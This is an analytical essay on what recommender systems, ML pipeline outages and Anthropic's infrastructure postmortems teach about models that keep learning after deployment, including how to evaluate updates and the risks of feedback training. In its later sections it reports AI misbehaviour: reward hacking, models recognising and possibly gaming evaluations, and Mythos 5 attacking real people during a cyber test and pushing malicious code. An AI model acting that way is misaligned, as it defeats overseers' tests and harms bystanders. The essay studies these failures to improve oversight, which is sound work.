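*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) argued that work on recommenders would help get far more capable AI to do what people want. Both kinds of system have to infer what people value from limited feedback and withstand manipulation. Recommenders already serve billions of users while intelligence agencies and companies seeking higher search rankings try to manipulate them, so researchers could quickly find out which ideas fail. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of it for advanced AI, though they could imagine 0.1% or 90%. That range is so wide that the guess is weak evidence. They also warned that success with recommenders could create false confidence if the methods stopped working above some level of capability.

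Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the alignment problem centers on systems that act deliberately and plan in situations their designers had not seen, and that recommenders do neither. One of the essay's authors replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out new sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah doubted this and thought most such systems were better understood as repeating what had worked before.

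This disagreement matters less for some failures than for others. Composer drifted towards asking questions by repeating whatever had avoided a penalty, which took no planning, so an engineer who has watched a recommender drift towards clickbait has directly relevant experience. But a video ranker can't recognise a simulation, as Composer sometimes can, so experience with rankers is almost no help in predicting what an agent will do with that ability. Shah's objection seems right for failures that depend on such abilities.

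In response to Vendrov and Nixon, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, it would be unclear which preference the company should believe. Without an agreed measure, nobody can say whether the industry has solved its own version of the alignment problem, which limits what others can learn from it. Vendrov and Nixon conceded in a 2021 note, added after criticism from Shah, that the evidence tying recommenders to concrete harms was weak and speculative.

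The record is more useful on the narrower question of how companies respond once they decide that something is wrong. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collects cases of this. Early recommenders optimised for clicks, which favoured attention-grabbing titles over good content. Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the recommendations. Most large systems later moved to classifiers trained on human-labelled examples of clickbait, which worked better than hand-designed measures.

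Stray and colleagues report that companies generally deal with problems one at a time, often after they are widespread, and that a fix can create a problem that is harder to measure. Optimising for time in the app, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. These patterns should transfer to agents, because they come from the people who write the reward and hardly depend on what kind of model they are training. The timing would be worse, though, because a round of user research, new metrics and new classifiers takes months if not years by Stray and colleagues' account. On a five-hour cycle, Cursor would release more than 400 checkpoints in three months.

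### The failures that nobody published

Most of what outsiders know about industrial continual learning comes from the companies that do it, and they have more reason to publish successes than failures. Consider a hypothetical case in which 100 teams try an update loop and 20 succeed. If 15 of the successful teams and 4 of the other 80 publish, 79% of the published accounts will describe successes, even though only 20% of the teams succeeded. The real size of this bias is hard to estimate because outsiders don't see the unpublished attempts.

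Stray and colleagues' own paper contains traces of it. Earlier versions left out Vendrov's and Nixon's names because their employer had decided to withhold them. The paper also reports that Facebook changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for well-being. Facebook has so many users that the effects could have been large, but no information about the outcome had appeared by 2021.

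The bias affects some conclusions much more than others. One honest account of a failure shows that the failure can happen, and an engineer can then check whether an agent has the mechanism that caused it. The absence of such accounts is only weak evidence that a failure is rare. Success rates and average gains from company papers deserve the most suspicion, including the improvements that ByteDance, Netflix and Cursor have reported.

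Survivorship bias also makes the record look better. Companies keep an update loop running where it works, which tends to be where labels arrive quickly, the model's influence is manageable and mistakes do little harm. They drop the loop, or never start one, where those conditions don't hold. The systems with ten years of history are therefore a favourable sample, and a general agent would be more like the cases it leaves out.

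Companies publish some failures. Cursor, for example, described two cases of reward hacking, but its engineers had already found a fix for both. Engineering blogs are much less likely to cover failures that a team never noticed or never fixed, so the published record probably makes these problems look easier to solve than they are.

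## Would most failures come from learning or from the systems around it?

Companies tend to publish their outages, since customers have already noticed them. One of the longest records comes from Google. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience to study one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model and passes it to a product. Papasian and Underwood found that most of the Google pipeline's outages were not mainly about machine learning.

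### Ninety-six outages at Google

Papasian and Underwood classified each outage by whether its cause lay in machine learning and, separately, by whether it lay in the system being distributed, meaning that many computers share the work and must stay coordinated. Their published summary gives no counts, and the two sources that give figures differ slightly. According to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), the notes for a Stanford course, 60 of 96 outages (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a later Google talk, McGlohon describes 30% as "inherent to ML", which leaves 70% that were not. The difference may come from wording, because an outage can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it.

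McGlohon also describes 40% of the outages as inherent to distributed systems. An outage could count under both headings or neither. At least 30% fall under neither, and any overlap between the headings would make that share larger. So a good part of the recorded outages came from faults that could have occurred in an ordinary program on one computer.

The course notes give examples such as a scheduler making a mistake or a program joining data from two sources incorrectly. McGlohon lists badly checked releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. In O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, Google engineers likewise call most faults in large machine-learning systems "basic, not subtle". They give the hypothetical example of a zip code field that the live system reads as a cost. The model's predictions would be badly wrong even though it had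 learned nothing false.

That fault would look exactly like a bad model to a user. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) says that there was no clear line at Google between quality problems caused by infrastructure and those caused by the model or its data. The percentages therefore depend on engineers' judgement, and they describe one pipeline at one company. I trust the exact split less than the finding that ordinary faults were common.

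### How a bot filter stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. One of its machine-learning models scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features. To keep up with attackers, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database on 18 November 2025 so that users could see some tables that had been hidden. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned duplicate columns, which were added to the file. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file over the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers'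 sites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence. Engineers stopped the bad file from spreading at 14:24, after the system had gone through about 35 five-minute cycles. They then sent out an older file, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

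For customers on an older version of the routing software, the same file caused no errors. Instead, every request got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. Monitoring only for crashes would have missed this.

The outage began in a learning system's update process, although nothing the model had learned was wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. Another instant change caused a second outage on 5 December, which stopped traffic for 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended gradual release and automatic rollback to configuration changes (Cloudflare, 2026). The bot filter now keeps using its old file if it receives a new one it can't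 read. That would have prevented the November crash, but a readable file with wrong contents could still get through unless monitoring detected its effects.

### Claude got worse while its weights stayed the same

Users complained that Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. Learning cannot explain it, because the weights of Anthropic's models are frozen between releases.

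The first bug began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how servers shared their work increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% of the total in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

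The second bug, a wrong setting, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in the step that picks the next token. Claude gives each possible token a probability and chooses among the likely ones, but a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

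Anthropic tests its systems and tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the server change made that day.

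Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes similar problems in spring 2026 to three changes again, this time in the software around the model. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, a deliberate trade-off that it later called wrong. On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once when the user returned, but it kept doing so every turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things. On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short, and broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

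The bug in idle sessions got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. After the company began investigating, it needed more than a week to find the cause. Outsiders had noticed that something was wrong. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which found the agent doing less research before it edited code. Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled their subscriptions.

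Faults that cause visible errors can be much quicker to fix. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced a fix on 27 November 2026, six minutes after the first notice of elevated errors. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) records an investigation opened a month earlier. Neither notice gives a cause, so they add little evidence about where faults come from.

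### What happens when a model learns from a fault?

The safest prediction about models that learn after deployment is that they will suffer ordinary faults in data, configuration and release, because the same mechanism causes these faults in both industrial systems and frontier models. A frontier model already runs on many servers behind several layers of software, and an update loop adds programs that log sessions, calculate rewards, train the model and send out new weights. Any of these can break, even if the learning method works well.

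A model that is still learning could also turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. Suppose Claude Code had been learning from its users while the idle-session bug was deleting its reasoning. The agent would have repeated itself, users would have complained, and the training program would have lowered the rewards without accounting for the bug. The model might have learned to avoid long tasks, or to rush its edits before its reasoning was deleted. Claude Code's weights were frozen, so its memory returned as soon as engineers fixed the bug, but a model that had been learning might have kept its new habits after the fix.

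Anthropic's token-selection bug would make the training calculation wrong even if every user's feedback were accurate. Cursor's training method needs on-policy data, a log of the model's own choices. If the serving software sometimes replaces the model's choice with a token to which the model gave a very low probability, training rewards or penalizes the model for a choice it didn't make.

Engineers may also mistake a bug for a change in the world. According to the Stanford notes, a large percentage of what looks like changing data on a monitoring dashboard comes from internal errors, such as a program filling in missing values incorrectly. Retraining, which makes sense when the world has changed, would in these cases teach the model to fit the bug.

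Faster updates leave less time to catch any of this. The table shows how many times a five-hour cycle like Composer's would have updated the model before Anthropic fixed or reversed each change.

| Problem in Claude's systems | Time until fix or reversal | Five-hour cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep answers short | 4 days | 19 |
| Stray characters in answers | 8 days | 38 |
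| Token-selection bug, up to the first rollback | 9 days | 43 |
| Reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 15 days | 72 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | 144 |
| Lower default reasoning | 34 days | 163 |

Not all of these updates would have done damage, since some of the bugs affected few sessions. But engineers would have had to find out which checkpoints had learned from bad data, and going back to a clean one would have lost the useful training since then. They would also have had more possible causes to investigate, because any recent checkpoint could have caused the complaints.

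More releases also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a serious fault. A developer that releases four models a year would expect one such fault every 250 years, while one that updates its model every five hours would release 1,752 updates a year and expect nearly two faults annually. This comparison overstates the risk of fast updates, because a small automatic update is probably less likely to contain a serious fault than a whole new model. Small changes are also easier to trace, and developers can release a fix sooner.

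Cloudflare's experience suggests that releases can be both frequent and cautious. In one week of 2026, it started more than 50 staged releases of the system that runs its customers' code. Staged releases work well for faults that quickly cause errors, but they would help much less with a fault like the idle-session bug, which Anthropic took 15 days to fix.

### Would failures of learning be rarer but worse?

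Counting outages gives a brief interruption the same weight as a disaster. According to the Stanford notes, failures specific to machine learning are less common but can be more dangerous, because they are hard to detect and fix. For example, fraud disputes arrive so late that a faulty fraud filter could bankrupt a small business before engineers fix it.

As a rough estimate from McGlohon's figures, 30 out of 100 outages would be inherent to machine learning. If each of those did, on average, more than about 2.3 times as much harm as each of the other 70, machine learning would account for most of the harm. A difference of that size seems quite possible.

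The count also leaves out failures that nobody recognised. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, warns that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to notice an incident. If Google's engineers recorded every ordinary outage but fewer than about 43% of the failures caused by machine learning, then most failures actually came from machine learning. Underwood co-wrote the original study but has since put more weight on quality. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, argue that the quality of a model's output is the only measure of reliability that matters. They cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor their model's performance in production.

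This objection is strong against the claim that ordinary faults will do most of the damage, but weaker against the claim that they will be common, because ordinary faults can go unnoticed too. Anthropic's 2025 faults lasted for days or weeks without causing an outage, so a count like Google's might have missed them. The Stanford notes predict that better tools will prevent more of the ordinary failures, so that those specific to machine learning will make up a larger share. Code review by AI models is an early example of such a tool. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code from the idle-session bug, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

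## How can anyone tell whether an update made the model better?

An ad-click model is about the easiest kind to score. Most clicks come soon after the prediction, and a large company collects enough of them to compare two checkpoints on the same traffic and quickly see which one predicts better. Predictions of purchases and fraud are harder to score. An agent's work is harder still, because often nobody records whether it was right.

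### Scoring predictions against clicks

One basic check is calibration. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, so 1,000 impressions (showings of an ad) predicted at 2% should yield about 20 clicks. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 clicks, so chance could easily explain any total from 11 to 29. With a million impressions, the expected total is 20,000, and chance would rarely move it by more than 1.4%. A company with heavy traffic can therefore notice a small calibration error the same day.

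Calibration alone can't show which of two models is better. Say that half of those 1,000 impressions have a true click rate of 3% and the other half 1%. A model that predicts 2% for all of them expects 20 clicks, and so does a model that gets each half right. Log loss separates the two. For a prediction p and an outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none, it is

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

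When the model predicts a 2% chance of a click, the log loss is 3.91 if the user clicks and 0.02 if not. Predicting 2% for every impression gives an average loss of 0.0980, while the model that distinguishes likelier clicks from less likely ones averages 0.0954, which is 2.7% lower. Predicting 4% for every impression when the true rate is 2% raises the average to 0.1044. AUC, the ranking measure that ByteDance used, would not change if the model doubled every prediction, because the order would stay the same. The seller would still lose money, because the auction multiplies each prediction by a bid.

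### Labels that come late or not at all

Purchases often take longer to observe than clicks. If a model correctly predicts that 5% of 1,000 people who click an ad will buy something, but only half of the buyers do so on the first day, the log will show 25 purchases after one day instead of 50. The model will then appear to have predicted twice as many purchases as it should have. Retraining on that log would halve its predictions, making them less accurate.

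The developer could wait a month for the remaining purchases, but the model would then be a month out of date. A quicker method is to divide the first day's count by the share of purchases that usually arrive within a day, which gives 25 / 0.5 = 50. This works until the delay changes. If a sale leads people to buy sooner, and 40 of the 50 buy on the first day, the same correction gives 40 / 0.5 = 80. Frequent updates make the problem worse because they are meant to use the newest data, which have the least complete labels.

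Ads that the system never showed have no outcome in the log, like Stripe's blocked payments, so there may be little data for scoring a new model that prefers different ads. Choosing some ads at random makes a comparison possible. If the old system showed ad B on a random 5% of 10,000 visits and got 15 clicks, each click counts as 20, so showing B every time should get about 300. But 15 is a small number, and the true figure could easily be 150 or 450. If the old system never showed B, the log provides no estimate, and the developer has to try the new model on real visitors.

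Abuse filters block some innocent messages and miss some abusive ones, and companies look for these errors through user reports, appeals and human review. Suppose a filter checks a million messages and blocks 10,000, and the company upholds 150 appeals. Judging by appeals alone, 1.5% of the blocks were wrong. Reviewers then read a random 500 of the blocked messages and find that 40 were innocent, which implies about 800 wrongful blocks. Most of the people affected never appealed. Missed abuse is harder to count. If one delivered message in 1,000 is abusive, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 delivered messages to estimate the rate to within a fifth. User reports take less work to collect, but a fall in reports after an update could mean either that the filter had improved or that people had given up reporting.

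Companies with long experience don't rely on one automatic score to judge an update. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers responsible for live models in fields including finance, chatbots and self-driving vehicles. Many released changes in stages to a growing share of users. They also kept several test sets up to date, so that a good average would not hide poor results for an important group. The researchers had expected this work to be easier to automate, but engineers reviewed and authorised each stage by hand. A model updated every five hours would need that approval four or five times a day.

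### Work without an answer key

The bookkeeping agent that investigates a supplier's invoices could correct the ledger, write to the supplier, or leave the entries alone and explain the mismatch. Two good accountants might disagree about which was best. If the agent puts a payment in the wrong account, an auditor might not find the error until eleven months later. A model updated every five hours would by then be about 1,600 updates past the version that made it. An ad model that updates every hour has a similar problem with purchases that take a month. But each version of an ad model makes the same kind of prediction, so what engineers learn about an old version usually applies to the current one. An agent's habits could change much more between versions.

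The user may also be unable to judge the work. Someone who delegates their accounts because they don't understand accounting can tell whether the agent was quick and polite, but not whether it chose the right tax category. Their thanks are therefore a poor label for correctness, which matters most.

The developer could pay accountants to review a random sample of sessions. A sample of 400 would measure a success rate near 80% to within about four points. If each review took an hour and the developer released an update every five hours, checking every release would take 240 full-time accountants, and they would still miss a decline of a point or two.

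### Why the usual software checks weaken

Engineers can check ordinary software by sending it a standard request and comparing the response with the expected one. Murphy and Underwood, who have run computing systems at large technology companies, explain why this method and two others work less well with language models.

Replaying a fixed set of questions to test an update requires a fixed set of answers. In one example, the question is how many legs humans have, and the expected answer is "Two". A more careful new version of the model replies that most people have two, but some have one or none because of accident, illness or a condition present from birth. This answer is arguably better, but the test marks it as a deviation. Questions with short, certain answers avoid this problem, but they tend to be unlike the work people give an agent.

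A developer can instead ask another language model to judge the answers. Brendan Burns of Microsoft said at a 2025 conference for reliability engineers that the company checked new models in its Azure cloud interface this way, and also counted how many employees clicked the equivalent of a thumbs-up. Murphy and Underwood recall that the audience was audibly surprised by the use of language models as judges. They think both checks help catch outrageous answers but don't measure quality on a clear scale, and few other companies have enough employees to copy the thumbs-up count.

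An imperfect judge can even give a worse model a higher score. Suppose an agent does 80% of its tasks correctly, and the judge passes 95% of the correct work and 40% of the incorrect work. The agent scores 84%. An update then lowers its true success rate to 78% but makes its mistakes more plausible, so the judge passes 60% of them. The score rises to 87%, and the developer releases the worse model. Checking the judge's verdicts against those of experts would reveal the problem, if the developer repeated the check as the agent's mistakes changed.

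Automatic alerts have a different weakness, which is that they need a measurement with a stable normal range, and even response time may not have one. A model that makes insurance decisions from a few inputs should reply within seconds, while one that summarises hundreds of pages will reasonably take longer. Alerts for crashes still work, but they miss many quality problems. Murphy and Underwood presume that checking each answer as the model writes it would take about as much computing power as producing it.

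The remaining option is the canary test, in which a small share of users gets the new version first while engineers watch for trouble. Murphy and Underwood argue that because a model's behaviour depends on what users do, which varies over time, the test may have to run longer than the release schedule allows. They add that companies often run several models at once, and these can influence one another, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison.

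The first difficulty becomes severe for an agent with few tasks. To detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 79% reliably, a developer needs about 25,000 scored tasks from each version. Cursor has enough traffic to collect them quickly. If the bookkeeping agent handled 500 tasks a day in the test group, the test would take seven weeks, and a five-hour loop would produce almost 250 newer versions in that time. If someone can score the tasks, a canary test could still catch a disastrous update within hours, because detecting a drop from 80% to 50% takes fewer than 100 tasks.

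Murphy and Underwood conclude that feedback from people using the live product is the only method known for sure to work. They are unhappy about this because it leaves quality control to the customers. Their conclusion also seems to overrate feedback when users can't judge the result. OpenAI had to withdraw its 2025 update to GPT-4o even though the update had passed its tests, including trials with users.

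### A test result belongs to one checkpoint

Better tests would not entirely solve the problem, because each result describes only the weights that were tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, traces the difficulty to a step people tend to overlook, which is that developers normally freeze a model before testing it. Evaluators and users therefore get the same model. If the weights then change during use, the evaluators' report gradually becomes outdated, and regulators who rely on it to approve a product face the same problem.

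The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request, and many have a good reason for asking. If training rewards satisfied users, the assistant may learn to give way whenever someone objects. The original tests of its abilities and refusals no longer apply, even though nobody has attacked it.

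Oxford AIGI gives no measurements of how quickly this would happen, and its assistant changes with every conversation. In a loop like Cursor's, the weights stay fixed for about five hours at a time, so evaluators could in principle test each release. The main obstacle is cost. In a conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) points out that the extensive safety testing done for major releases is too expensive to repeat continually.

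Even in ordinary development, a test result can soon go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. The newer checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The earlier result would have led people to underestimate the newer checkpoint.

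A single five-hour update would usually change much less than that, so most results should remain roughly right for a while. But small losses can add up. If each update lowers a model's score on some ability by 0.05 points, no comparison between neighbouring versions will detect the loss, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks, the score will have fallen by five points. Comparing each release with a fixed older checkpoint, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

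Testing more often creates new problems. Oxford AIGI and Chan both warn that a model tested constantly may learn to do well on the tests, for example if records of them get into its training data. Keeping those records out helps, but the developer can still be misled when it chooses among checkpoints. If it separately scores 20 checkpoints on 500 tasks each, and all of them have a true success rate of 80%, the highest score will on average be more than three points too high by luck. A developer that releases the top-scoring checkpoint will think it has improved the model, but a second test on fresh tasks would correct the mistake.

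Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which takes less work and doesn't need an answer key. A tester changes an input in a way that should make no difference and checks whether the output stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. For the bookkeeping agent, a tester could rename the supplier and see whether the agent still finds the same errors. This would expose inconsistent behaviour, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time would pass. Chan notes that nobody had yet applied such tests to continual learning and expects they would not be enough.

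Oxford AIGI would rather look inside the model. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might see the features weakening before the behaviour changed. Oxford AIGI acknowledges in its essay that current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and that researchers have no mature way to follow its features through training. The check would also miss any new route to the dangerous behaviour that bypassed those 50 features.

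### Models that suspect a test

Many safety tests measure what a model chooses to do, which may depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

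A model could consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or believe it and act as usual, so the 96% doesn't measure how often the model faked its behaviour. Learning after deployment didn't produce the suspicion either, since Anthropic's models don't update from use between releases. The 96% also comes from one test, and a model might be just as suspicious during real work, in which case its suspicion would not help it behave differently in tests. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests but only 5% of real sessions could tell them apart very well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether models can distinguish evaluations from real use, as well as whether they sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory.

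Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspecting a test changes what Mythos 5.2 does. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test appears to shape a choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This measure is closer to what a developer needs than the 96%, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. A model that double-checks its arithmetic because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that hides an intention to cheat.

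The main difficulty in judging an update loop is that better behaviour and better detection of tests can produce the same score. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. If experts can't settle this for a few major releases, an automatic check is unlikely to settle it for an update every five hours.

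Bad behaviour in a test is still useful evidence. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the incident. The model often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

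A pass and a failure on a safety test deserve different weight, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one update in ten makes a model dangerous, a dangerous version fails the test 80% of the time, and a safe version fails 2% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous versions learn to recognise the test and fail only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 8%, while a failure still raises it to 53%. Repeated safety tests would therefore still be worth running to detect danger, but a long series of passes would be much less reassuring than it appears.

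### Tasks with checkable results

Programming gives the strongest reason for optimism because compilers and test suites can check code automatically, and their results don't depend on what the agent suspected while writing it. The developer can also replay old tasks with a new checkpoint and get labels in minutes. Mathematical proofs that a computer can verify offer the same advantage. For these tasks, a general agent can have better labels than an ad model, which has to wait for a person to click.

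But the labels cover only part of the job. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. However, on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, but specifically on verifiable tasks. Code that passes its tests can also be hard to maintain, which is one reason to track signs of quality that take longer to appear, such as whether Composer's edits stay in the code.

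An update could therefore improve the work that a developer can check while making the rest worse. For example, 60% of an agent's tasks might have reliable checks. If an update raised success by 5 points on those tasks and lowered it by 10 points on the others, the agent would get 1 point worse overall, but the developer's dashboard would show a 5-point gain.

Automatic checks can also help with some of the remaining work. A program can verify that the bookkeeping agent's ledger balances and that every recorded payment appears on a bank statement, which would catch many errors within seconds. It would not catch a payment of the right amount that the agent had assigned to the wrong supplier.

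## Would a model trained on user feedback learn to please or manipulate people?

When no program can check an agent's work, the developer can still use reactions from users, which are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. Social media and advertising companies have done this for years, with mixed results. Facebook rewarded posts that got people talking and, according to its own researchers, made its feed angrier. Google ran long experiments on how people respond to search ads and concluded that it should show fewer of them.

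### Thirty points for a comment

At the start of 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". Stray and colleagues knew of no published results from this change, but Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported some results from internal documents. Facebook's public reason for the change was research suggesting that passively watching videos harmed people's well-being. According to the documents, another reason was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

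Facebook scored posts by the responses they got. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100. A news story with 20 likes, 10 angry-face reactions and 10 significant comments would score 370, even if all ten were insults.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests that August, people spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, people got more meaningful material from their close contacts. But in surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that its most divisive posts did best. One Polish political party's social media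 team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Nieman Lab (2021) recalls a 2019 report in which the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

Facebook's data scientists worked on fixes. The ranking gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to pass along a chain of reshares, and early tests showed that reducing this weight for civic and health topics reduced false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if that would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, so the company was judging proposed fixes by the flawed measure they were meant to correct.

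Several publishers told Facebook that they had changed what they posted, which is fairly good evidence that they did. The evidence that politics became more hostile as a result is weaker, because it consists of complaints and internal reports, without a comparison group. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

Much of the harm at Facebook came through publishers, who noticed which posts succeeded and produced more of them. A chatbot writes its own answers, so training can make the same adjustment directly. The change would also be harder to discover, because engineers would have to infer it from the model's behaviour, whereas the Polish party could tell Facebook's researchers what it was doing and why.

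### How Google measured ad blindness

People who keep seeing poor ads become less inclined to click on any ad, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect. An ordinary A/B test can miss both effects because people's habits change slowly. Suppose that showing more ads raises clicks by 12% at once, but people's willingness to click gradually falls by 15%. If the fall follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 40 days, clicks are still up by 7% at the end of a two-week test, but they eventually settle about 5% below where they started.

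*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the slow effect from the immediate one. After two groups had seen different ads for about three months, the researchers showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must have come from what people had learned earlier. To track this learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the new treatment to a new random group each day and compared that group with the long-exposed one. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, but only the long-exposed group had had time to adjust.

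The experiments showed that ad quality drove the change in habits. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured quality by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to, and used short-term measurements to predict the long-term effect. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to people's satisfaction after a click. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

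A newer experiment on Facebook fits Google's conclusion that quality matters. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that replacing targeted ads with untargeted ones sharply reduced clicks and long-run engagement. They also hid 82% of the ads that some users would have seen, and these people spent only 6% more time on the site. This doesn't contradict Google's finding, which was about willingness to click. That can fall a long way while people go on using the service.

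Google benefited from waiting because bad ads eventually reduced clicks, which it was already counting. At Facebook, angry posts increased comments, which the company was counting, so a longer test of the same measure might have kept showing success. A long experiment on a learning agent would have the same limitation. It could reveal that people get tired of being interrupted, since they would start to ignore the agent, but it might not reveal a harm that keeps them coming back.

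### Do recommenders make people easier to predict?

A recommender could improve its accuracy by changing people's tastes to make them easier to predict, even if it learned nothing more about people.

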